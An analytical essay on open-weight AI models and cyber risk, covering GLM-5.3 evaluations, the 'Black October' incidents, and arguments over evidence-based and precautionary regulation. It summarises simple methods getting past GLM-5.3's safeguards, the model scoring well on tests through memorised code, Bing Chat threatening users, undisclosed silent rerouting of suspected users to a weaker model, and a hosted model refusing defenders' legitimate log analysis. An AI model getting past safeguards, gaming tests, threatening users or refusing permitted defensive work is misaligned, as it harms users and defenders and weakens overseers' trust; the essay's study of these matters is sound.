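Z.ai presented the release as helpful to defenders. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once they had the weights. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

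The weights came out about two weeks after the announcement, which gave outsiders little time to prepare. However, defenders had already had Mythos Preview for more than four months and had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

### What the assessments found

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its assessment on 17 September and described GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit 50 times and Claude Mythos Preview 56 times.

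A difference of six successes could easily be chance. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from GLM-5.3 being about 3 percentage points better to Mythos Preview being about 6 points better. GLM-5.3 succeeded 12 per cent of the time, so with a 6-point advantage Mythos Preview would succeed about 50 per cent more often. The test shows that the two models were close, but it doesn't establish that they were equal.

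Anthropic also tested the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These results suit Anthropic commercially because it competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but other testers also met little resistance from the model.

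Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so the comparison matters less than it may seem to. Stronger safeguards on GLM-5.3 would mainly have hindered casual misusers and people using Z.ai's own service.

The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Code it reproduced from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so much of the original code had evidently been in its training data. Scores on tests like this can therefore overstate how well a model would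 find a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code in this way.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran an experiment that is less open to this objection because it used software released after the model. Mozilla often publishes fixes for flaws in its Firefox browser before most users receive them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build attacks on the versions people were still running. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch reported it.

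Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials, so a newcomer could not have done the same for $1,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after Epoch spent about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

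Anthropic's forecast of capabilities was more accurate than Lambert's. GLM-5.3, an open model, nearly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, though Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before that. Lambert's cost estimate was also too high for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his guess, and anyone can rent access to it. He had warned readers not to rely on his figures.

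The July results for Kimi K3 were reassuring. The model did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. Within a few weeks, GLM-5.3 also made these results outdated as evidence about open models in general.

### The first six weeks

On 6 October Lambert argued that the warnings about harm were not coming true. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people feared and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". In his view, the leading critics of open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that open models would cripple computer infrastructure on an unprecedented scale, and these critics were "set up to be wrong". He added that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

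The argument is fairly strong against a prediction of immediate, widespread disruption. If attackers had shut down hospitals or power grids in several countries in September, the public would have known, even if nobody could tell which model the attackers had used.

Six weeks without a reported attack is weak evidence against slower or less visible harm. An attacker has to learn to use the model, choose a target and break in. The victim then has to notice, which can take months, and investigators have to work out what happened and decide to publish it. Suppose that an attack takes six months on average to become public, with the same chance of coming to light each week. If attacks were spread evenly over the first six weeks after the release, only about 11 per cent would be public by the end of that period. If there had been five serious attacks, there would still be a 57 per cent chance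 that none was public. A quiet six weeks was therefore likely whether or not the release had done harm.

Some of the people who expected harm had described the slower kind. Before GLM-5.3 existed, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, expected in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would manage teams of AI agents that would break into networks and extend their access with only occasional supervision. That would make existing criminal groups more productive, so thefts and extortion would rise gradually. Six weeks is too short to tell such a rise from ordinary variation.

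Lambert's claim about April requires a further inference, because Mythos did not leak then. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months fixing flaws with the help of Mythos and other closed models. An attacker with the same ability in April would have faced weaker defences, so the quiet in September is even weaker evidence about a leak in April than about the release in August. But people who favoured withholding Mythos cannot claim the quiet as proof that the delay worked, since September would also have been quiet if the danger had been small all along.

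### Could anyone trace an attack to GLM-5.3?

Blanco reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But investigators would find it hard to attribute one to the model even if attackers were using it every day.

Z.ai has no record of what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own computers, and victims of an attack usually can't tell what software was used to plan it. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams watch for misuse and block it. If Saxe is right, attackers will mostly use the models that are hardest for investigators to identify. A public count of incidents attributed to specific models would then understate the risk of open models relative to closed ones.

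Saxe draws the opposite policy conclusion. He wants companies to release more open weights and make their closed models widely available, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before they release it. He also points out that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. A quiet period of a few years is better evidence than one of six weeks, but it concerns deception, and a model that builds exploits by itself gives attackers a different capability.

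Reports that an attack used "open" AI can also mislead. In the week when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. The attack cannot have depended on GLM-5.3's weights, because Z.ai had not yet published them. An agent also includes software that gives a model tools and instructions, and that software can be open when the model is closed.

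### Black October

Two weeks after Lambert's post, there was a rush of security news that some people called "Black October", most of it on 21 and 22 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Details leaked before fixes were ready, and the maintainers had to prepare emergency ones. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reports a flaw in GitLab, a system programmers use to store and share code. The flaw had the highest possible severity score and was present in versions going back twelve years.

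There were also actual break-ins. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written news digest, reports that a version of the programming tool LiteLLM stole passwords and that the hosting company Zeabur was closing after intruders compromised 321,810 accounts. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, asked whether every week would now look like this.

Much of the news consisted of disclosures, though people who had expected harm could easily read it as confirmation. A disclosure is often a success for defenders, because somebody finds a flaw and reports it, and the software's makers repair it. From 2014, any attacker who discovered the GitLab flaw could have used it, but after October it worked only against people who had not installed the repair. If AI helps defenders search old software, the number of disclosures should rise sharply even if attackers gain nothing.

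Disclosures also help attackers, because they point to flaws that many people have not yet fixed. Somebody soon tried to use the GitLab flaw against Alpine Linux, a widely used free operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that Alpine's team rebuilt the server afterwards. They had found that updating GitLab was not enough, because the underlying flaw was in another component that also needed updating.

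Whether October was good or bad for security therefore depends on who acted faster, attackers or defenders, which a count of disclosures does not measure. More useful measures would be how many flaws attackers used before a repair was available, how long users took to install repairs, and how much damage attackers did in the meantime. Epoch's Firefox experiment shows that an open model can make the time between a repair's release and its installation more dangerous. It does not show how often criminals exploit this, and Ament and colleagues expressly make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

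The break-ins are better evidence of harm, but poor evidence about GLM-5.3. Microsoft attributed a compromise of the software company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. According to Le Fil IA, the group used ARTEX, an open framework for AI agents, to attack more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, and sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. This automated attack is worrying but, as with the attack on Taiwan, the open framework may have been running a closed model. In another item on the list, a researcher said that Claude, a closed model, had broken the keys of eMudhra, an Indian company that issues security certificates. The keys, one of which was the number 4, were very weak.

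Even if an investigator proved that GLM-5.3 was used to plan one of these attacks, the marginal risk of the release would still be unclear, because the attackers might have managed with GLM-5.2 or a closed model. Estimating that risk would require comparing attacks before and after the release, and allowing for improvements in closed models and defensive programmes over the same months.

### Lambert's second thoughts

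On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his earlier post but was "nervous about it". He still thought the language of disaster was exaggerated. He took reports that emergency responders were under strain as a sign that the system was working, and he thought people were good at muddling through. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Even Epoch's Firefox exploit would need somebody to lure victims to a website.

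He withdrew the word "fine", or at least was no longer sure of it, and now expected an expensive, forced change in how people build and maintain software. He said he should have been more specific about what "fine" meant, and gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He called Mowshowitz's warning of chaos more reasonable than some others, but said the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

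Lambert has a stake in the argument, as Anthropic does. In June he co-wrote an op-ed against restrictions, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026). He also says that he is not an expert on cybersecurity. His reconsideration is more credible because it went against his own side, but he was responding to a week of alarming news in October that provided rather little evidence about open models. It would be as easy to read too much into that news as it was for him to read too much into the quiet in September.

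Lambert had called the critics' prediction falsifiable, but he tested a version largely in his own words. The warnings he quotes don't specify a date or an amount of harm. Anthropic's statement that the fallout "could be severe" is consistent with nothing happening. Wiblin's "actual disaster" is a stronger claim, but it has no deadline, and it concerned a model that would have faced the defences in place in April.

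Lambert's position was no easier to refute. His scenario in which everything was "fine" included "a clear increase in cybersecurity incidents", and he expected an acceleration in risk rather than a sudden jump. Brockman had also predicted an acceleration, so if hacking gets steadily worse through 2027, that outcome will fit both men's predictions.

The release could have settled something between the two sides only if they had agreed before August on something to count, such as hospitals that lose service to hackers, and on how large an increase by what date would prove one of them wrong. Lambert's notes to his 25 October podcast with co-host Florian Brand, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), list "What will change our minds?" among the topics, but by then the weights had been public for about eight weeks.

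## When the demand for evidence delays action

Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the two sides had not agreed on what evidence would settle their argument. California politicians had the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to write and follow safety plans. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter against the bill from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

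Newsom also said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Satisfying both demands is hard because the most convincing evidence of a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself. An essay in Transformer from around that time observed that ideally nobody will ever have such evidence.

### The case for evidence first

Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), defends evidence-based policy but defines evidence broadly. In medicine, evidence often means randomised trials. The science of testing AI is too immature for that, so Bommasani and colleagues also accept historical comparisons, computer modelling, simulations and tests in which evaluators try to make a system misbehave. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would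 do great harm without seeing one explode.

They also want governments to adopt policies that produce more evidence. Developers would publish their safety practices and the results of tests before release. Outside evaluators would get legal protection for testing models in good faith, and employees for reporting dangers. A reporting system would collect cases of harm after release, as regulators do for medicines.

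Other supporters require stronger evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risks. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer writing as prof serious (2026) argues that rules based on speculative harms can protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that would reveal the real risks. The engineer would act in advance to prevent failures with "a credible technical basis", but otherwise prefers to watch closely and intervene quickly.

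Quick intervention is a reasonable plan for a closed model, which its developer can take offline, but it comes too late for weights that people have already copied.

### Biases in the evidence

Casper and colleagues object to a standard of evidence so high that even rules for gathering evidence have to wait until it is met. They also think existing research neglects some risks for reasons that have little to do with how serious those risks are.

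Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but find it harder to detect subtle associations that affect how the model describes people. New dangers leave no record at all. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount safety warnings.

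The evidence also depends on who does the research. Most researchers come from a few countries, and tests of fairness designed around Western concerns can miss discrimination by caste in India. Many also have ties to the industry. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 essay calling for evidence-based AI policy had commercial affiliations that the essay did not disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to check the essay's claims, but they do not show that the claims are wrong.

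Only some of these biases make AI look safer than it is. The benefits of open weights are also hard to measure, especially those lost when a restriction stops a small company from building a product. Some tests, such as simulated attacks on networks with no defenders, exaggerate danger. The biases are a strong argument for independent research, but a weaker one for assuming that the true risk is higher than the published estimates.

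### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to postpone regulation. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supported organisations that would call for more studies.

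Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which industry various quotations are about, to show how little the language has changed. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Both sound much like the letter against SB 1047, but the resemblance is weak evidence of bad faith, because people who honestly think the evidence is thin would say the same things.

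When tobacco companies asked for more evidence, smoking was already killing people and doctors could count the deaths. The companies were ignoring evidence they had. An AI company that makes the same request about a pandemic that has not happened may be describing a real gap, because there are no victims to count. The comparison with tobacco is much closer for fake sexual images made with open models, which have already harmed people.

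Climate change is a better comparison for future harms. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later predicted warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. A government could therefore have had good evidence long before most of the damage occurred. But climate forecasts are based on physics, and independent scientists could check them. A forecast that terrorists will use an open model depends on what people will choose to do, which nobody can predict as reliably.

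AI companies also behave differently from tobacco and oil companies. Hiscott acknowledges that some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own technology, though perhaps to persuade regulators that only they can manage it. Companies that sell access to closed models could also profit from restrictions on open-weight competitors, whereas no cigarette maker stood to gain from a warning about cigarettes. Bommasani and colleagues, who draw on the histories of both tobacco and oil, explicitly do not claim that AI companies share those industries' motives.

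In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 2,664 public comments on 40 American government consultations about AI. Universities, civil-society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, which would not be expected if businesses were overwhelming officials with research. About half of the business comments cited work from the commenter's own organisation, a share not reliably different from that of the other groups.

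Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies control regulators through public comments alone. They still suspect that businesses' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, because businesses cite so little evidence themselves. But the small number of citations is weak evidence of a motive to delay. The study also checked where researchers worked, not who paid them, so it would have missed the tobacco companies' main method, which was to fund outside researchers.

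The comparison holds only for the conflict of interest. A developer that profits from releasing a model and controls the test results can demand evidence that only the developer can supply. This conflict justifies independent testing and a duty to disclose, even if everyone involved is honest, but it does not make any particular model more likely to be dangerous.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". Slow science is only one cause. Developers keep much of what they know private. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Major laws usually take years to pass, while the abilities of the best models change within months.

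In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues write that a large gap in the evidence on open weights is that nobody knows how well technical safeguards prevent misuse in practice. One promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot later did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. They also found no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's decision that its risk is acceptable.

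They generally avoid recommending policies, but they write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including those from versions that other people modify. This puts a burden of production on developers, meaning they must provide evidence about the risks, but they don't say whether a developer may release a model if the evaluation is inconclusive.

The 2026 edition also shows how quickly evidence can become outdated. It covers research published before December 2025 and puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. It came out in February, before closed models' hacking ability jumped in April and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the lag on hacking was shorter.

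Governments can avoid part of the dilemma with measures that help whether or not a given model is dangerous. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Screening would hinder an attacker who used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so nobody has to prove the marginal risk of a release first. But Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence yet on how well such measures work against AI-related threats.

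### Where the two camps agree

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

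The 2024 essay they criticise asks for a high standard of evidence only when policy is "highly committal". The two positions are therefore closer than the titles suggest. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals, all of them process rules:

| Type | Proposed goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute to study risks and evaluate models |
| Documentation | Registration of leading models; basic facts and intended uses; the developer's own risk assessment; an independent risk assessment; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
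| Accountability | Access to these documents for regulators and, with redactions, the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors |
| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one by setting up a government institute.

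Requiring every developer to produce a risk assessment would also correct an incentive to avoid learning about risks. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff could use the document in court. A company that investigates a risk may then be worse off than one that doesn't. Courts could also compare a careless assessment with better ones.

Bommasani and colleagues also favour disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Brooks, who opposes restrictions without strong evidence, would accept an outside evaluation before release. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms.

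Some of the 15 goals would work badly for open weights. A developer can register a model and assess its risks before release, but can't monitor private copies or shut them down afterwards. Users can also remove labels from the content they produce. Developers can put identifying patterns in the weights to help trace copies, but researchers have not yet found a way to make the patterns reliably survive modification.

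A process rule can also restrict release in practice. If a developer must wait six months for an independent assessment, the rule has the effect of a six-month ban. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to assess risks, but those promises do little to help a university or a small company that wants to publish weights.

### A standard that rises with the severity of the measure

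The common ground suggests a sliding standard of proof, under which a government needs only weak evidence to require a report, stronger evidence to delay a release, and the strongest evidence to ban one. How strong the evidence must be for each measure is still a value judgment, as the argument about inductive risk implies, but the threshold formula, *B* / (*B* + *L*), shows why the standard should vary with the measure.

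The figures below are invented:

| Measure | Loss if the model is harmless (*B*) | Harm prevented if it is dangerous (*L*) | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | $6 billion | $9 billion | 40% |
| Three-month delay | $500 million | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Testing and incident reports | $10 million | $990 million | 1% |
| Labels that users can easily remove | $10 million | $1 million | 91% |

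The last row shows that a measure must be cheap and also prevent enough harm to justify a low standard of evidence. Tests and reports prevent harm mainly by changing later decisions, so they prevent almost none if no result would lead a government or developer to act differently.

Gathering evidence can become a permanent substitute for a decision, because one more study nearly always seems worth its modest cost, and an official who orders it can put off a choice that would anger somebody. In 1966, two years after the Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer, the United States adopted a disclosure rule that made companies print a single line on cigarette packets saying that smoking "may be hazardous". The industry lobbied against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota, and weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts, even though the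 evidence already supported heavier measures.

The evidence on open-weight models may never seem complete, because models change faster than researchers can study them. If a regulator insisted on repeating the 2025 laboratory trial with current models before deciding, it would have to start again after every major release.

A government could limit the delay by ordering tests, allowing 90 days for them, and announcing in advance whether the developer may publish if the results are inconclusive. It would then have to decide who bears the burden of persuasion, which a request for more research leaves open. Transformer's essay suggests testing the sincerity of people who ask for more evidence by asking them which findings would justify action. Those who want a restriction should likewise say which findings would persuade them to lift it.

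## The precautionary principle and the charge that it cuts both ways

A government that orders tests on a model and gets an inconclusive result still has to decide what to do. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action in such cases, before harm is scientifically certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to past mistakes such as asbestos, whose dangers people disregarded for lack of proof until it was too late to prevent severe damage. Critics reply that restrictions also carry risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid them too. Whether the critics are right depends on which version of the principle they are criticizing.

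### Three versions

The mildest well-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Principle 15 applies to AI only by analogy, and it rules out only one excuse for inaction. A government would break the rule if it refused to test a frontier open-weight model merely because nobody had proved that such models cause mass deaths. It could still refuse on the grounds that the tests cost too much for what they reveal. The rule also doesn't apply merely because a release is irreversible, since publishing weights is not in itself damage.

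A stronger version came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped to convene the meeting, describes it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants' statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

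Under the Wingspread version, a developer would have to keep a frontier model's weights private unless it could show that the model was safe enough to publish. People whom the release might affect would take part in the decision and would also have to consider alternatives, such as offering the model only through the developer's own servers. The statement sets no standard of proof. In its commentary, SEHN expects those responsible to "vouch for its harmlessness", which could be read as a demand for certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that a common misreading and says that shifting the burden only requires the proponent to prove safety up to some threshold.

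The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in a 2006 paper, *A Core Precautionary Principle*. It starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which Jeffrey thought extremely pessimistic. In the encyclopedia's example, one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies the rule only under conditions adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

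- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes reliably.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Under Gardiner's rule, the developer of a frontier model should keep its weights private if all four conditions hold, and nobody has to estimate the chance of disaster first. The rule doesn't apply if any condition fails.

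### The precautionary case against open frontier weights

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), an essay from February, contains most of the material for a precautionary argument, although its author does not support regulating open-source AI today. The argument can be put as five premises:

1. Somebody could use a frontier open-weight model to cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic.
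2. The developer cannot stop them once the weights are public.
3. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is.
4. Keeping the weights private would prevent it.
5. The worst that could follow from keeping them private is acceptable.

The strongest claim is that the developer loses control of the model. But society can still defend itself through measures such as DNA screening and software patches, whichever model an attacker uses.

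The evidence that a catastrophe is possible is more mixed. The essay cites a written test of knowledge useful for weapons, on which an OpenAI model scored about 87 per cent and human experts scored 60. Written tests can mislead, since Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave beginners no clear advantage in a laboratory. However, Anthropic could not rule out that a later model would help a state weapons programme. A catastrophe is a realistic possibility, though nobody has shown that it is likely.

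The probability is only partly unknown. If competent estimates run from 2 to 30 per cent, every estimate supports restriction when the threshold for restriction is 1 per cent, and release when it is 40 per cent. A special rule for uncertainty is useful only when the threshold falls within the range of estimates.

The weakest premise, for now, is that keeping the weights private would prevent the catastrophe, because another developer may publish a similar model. This possibility can even reverse what maximin recommends. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a restriction 10:

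| | Dangerous model, restriction works | Harmless model | Dangerous model, but somebody else publishes a similar one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −10 | −10 | −110 |
| Release | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The worst outcome of restricting is now a loss of 110, against 100 for releasing, so maximin favours release. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances. Restriction is never more than 10 units worse, while release could be 90 worse, so this rule favours restriction.

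Maximin and minimax regret conflict in the same way in an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. People must decide whether to treat a dying lake with a chemical that harms animals and may not save the lake. Hansson thinks the precautionary rule is maximin, which he takes to support leaving the lake alone. Others defend minimax regret, which supports treatment. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two contradictory rules.

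In Steel's summary of Gardiner's conditions, the precaution must be certain to avert the catastrophe. Meeting that condition would remove the last column of the table, and both rules would then favour restriction. But no country acting alone can be sure of averting the catastrophe while foreign laboratories publish models of similar ability.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection casts doubt on the claim that the worst result of restriction is acceptable. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) attacks strong versions of the principle, which require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that such a principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all.

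Doctors face a choice of this kind when they give patients antibiotics before surgery. The drugs protect against infection, but heavy use helps resistant bacteria evolve. Some defenders of precaution reply that only the risk of infection matters in that setting. Steel rejects this reply because it gives doctors no reason to disregard resistance, which is a plausible and significant harm.

The Wingspread statement has the same problem if a government reads it literally. Restricting open weights is also an activity, and the government is its proponent. If the restriction could leave hospitals less able to defend their networks, it raises a threat to health, and the government would have to prove that the restriction is safe. Each side could then demand proof of safety that the other cannot provide.

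The Rio version avoids this contradiction because it doesn't order anyone to act. Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial, since everybody already accepts that action need not wait for absolute proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everybody accepts this, and cites many cases in which people used the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation. The tobacco industry's long campaign based on this argument is reason enough to think the weak version has some use.

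### What restriction might cost

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026) argues that limiting access to powerful models would hand control over AI to a few companies and officials, give outsiders less chance to find faults, and lead governments to neglect their defences.

The case for the first harm rests on events in June. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. When users were suspected of trying to copy the model's abilities into a smaller one, Anthropic's system passed their requests to a weaker model without telling them. Researchers protested, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. On 12 June, after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic found the order too complex to follow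 and withdrew both models from everyone.

Neither the company nor the government could have done this to a model that people were already running on their own machines. The episode supports the worry Brooks raised in AI Frontiers about dependence on a few firms. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting abuse of power, because public complaints led Anthropic to disclose the switch within two days.

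The other two harms are harder to establish. The Stimson Center concedes that one company may or may not be better at finding faults than a large, scattered community of developers. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that protects American civilian networks, but gives no evidence that restrictions on AI caused the proposal. A government can both limit a model and pay for better defences. The article also accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

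### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence that restriction can weaken defence comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. After a hosted model refused to analyse the attack logs, the company turned to an open one. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigns for open models, reports in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions and reached some datasets and credentials. He adds that Hugging Face ran the open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and so avoided sending stolen credentials or other sensitive data to an outside provider.

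One case is enough to refute the claim that safeguards on closed models never hinder defenders, but not to show how often they do or how much damage follows. Ng does not estimate how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusal, or how it would have managed without an open model. Defenders have little reason to report that a hosted model did as they asked, so public accounts probably overstate how common refusals are.

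The case is also better evidence for keeping existing open models available than for releasing stronger ones. GLM-5.2 was already public, so Hugging Face would still have had it under a ban on new releases above its level. Evidence for releasing a stronger model would be a case in which GLM-5.2 failed and a better open model would have succeeded.

Closed-model companies could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders a version that refuses less. That would not help a victim who is unwilling to send secrets to another company, and verifying defenders during an attack takes time. Still, restricting open weights would do less harm with such a scheme than without one.

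### The open-weight paradox

Restriction might also fail to reduce risk if it pushes people towards models that nobody supervises. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limits on access may move risks elsewhere unless governments offer a supervised alternative. He expects people to turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. Poorer countries would suffer most. Only 39 countries host public cloud centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs, so many governments can adapt an existing model but can't train their own.

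Gomes supports the prediction with evidence about other restrictions. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. People do evade rules on AI, and weights are easier to smuggle than chips. But we can't infer what a terrorist would do from office workers' use of forbidden chatbots, and neither figure shows that total risk went up. A ban that many people evade can still prevent harm if it stops some dangerous people, although dangerous people may be the most determined to evade it.

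The paper compares three policies: restriction alone, restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and open weights with safeguards built into the chips that run them. Gomes prefers the third but concedes that older chips without the safeguards would stay in use for years. One of the proposed rules would tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission. This would end open-weight release of those models in the usual sense, because a model is open only if people are free to copy its weights. The paper makes a good case that restrictions need a substitute, but its own remedy would still restrict the most capable models.

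### Can the principle still pick a side?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that Sunstein's objection assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Gardiner's conditions rule out the first assumption. In an earlier article on climate change, Gardiner (2004) argues that many critics are really disputing whether the conditions hold in a particular case, which is not an objection to the principle.

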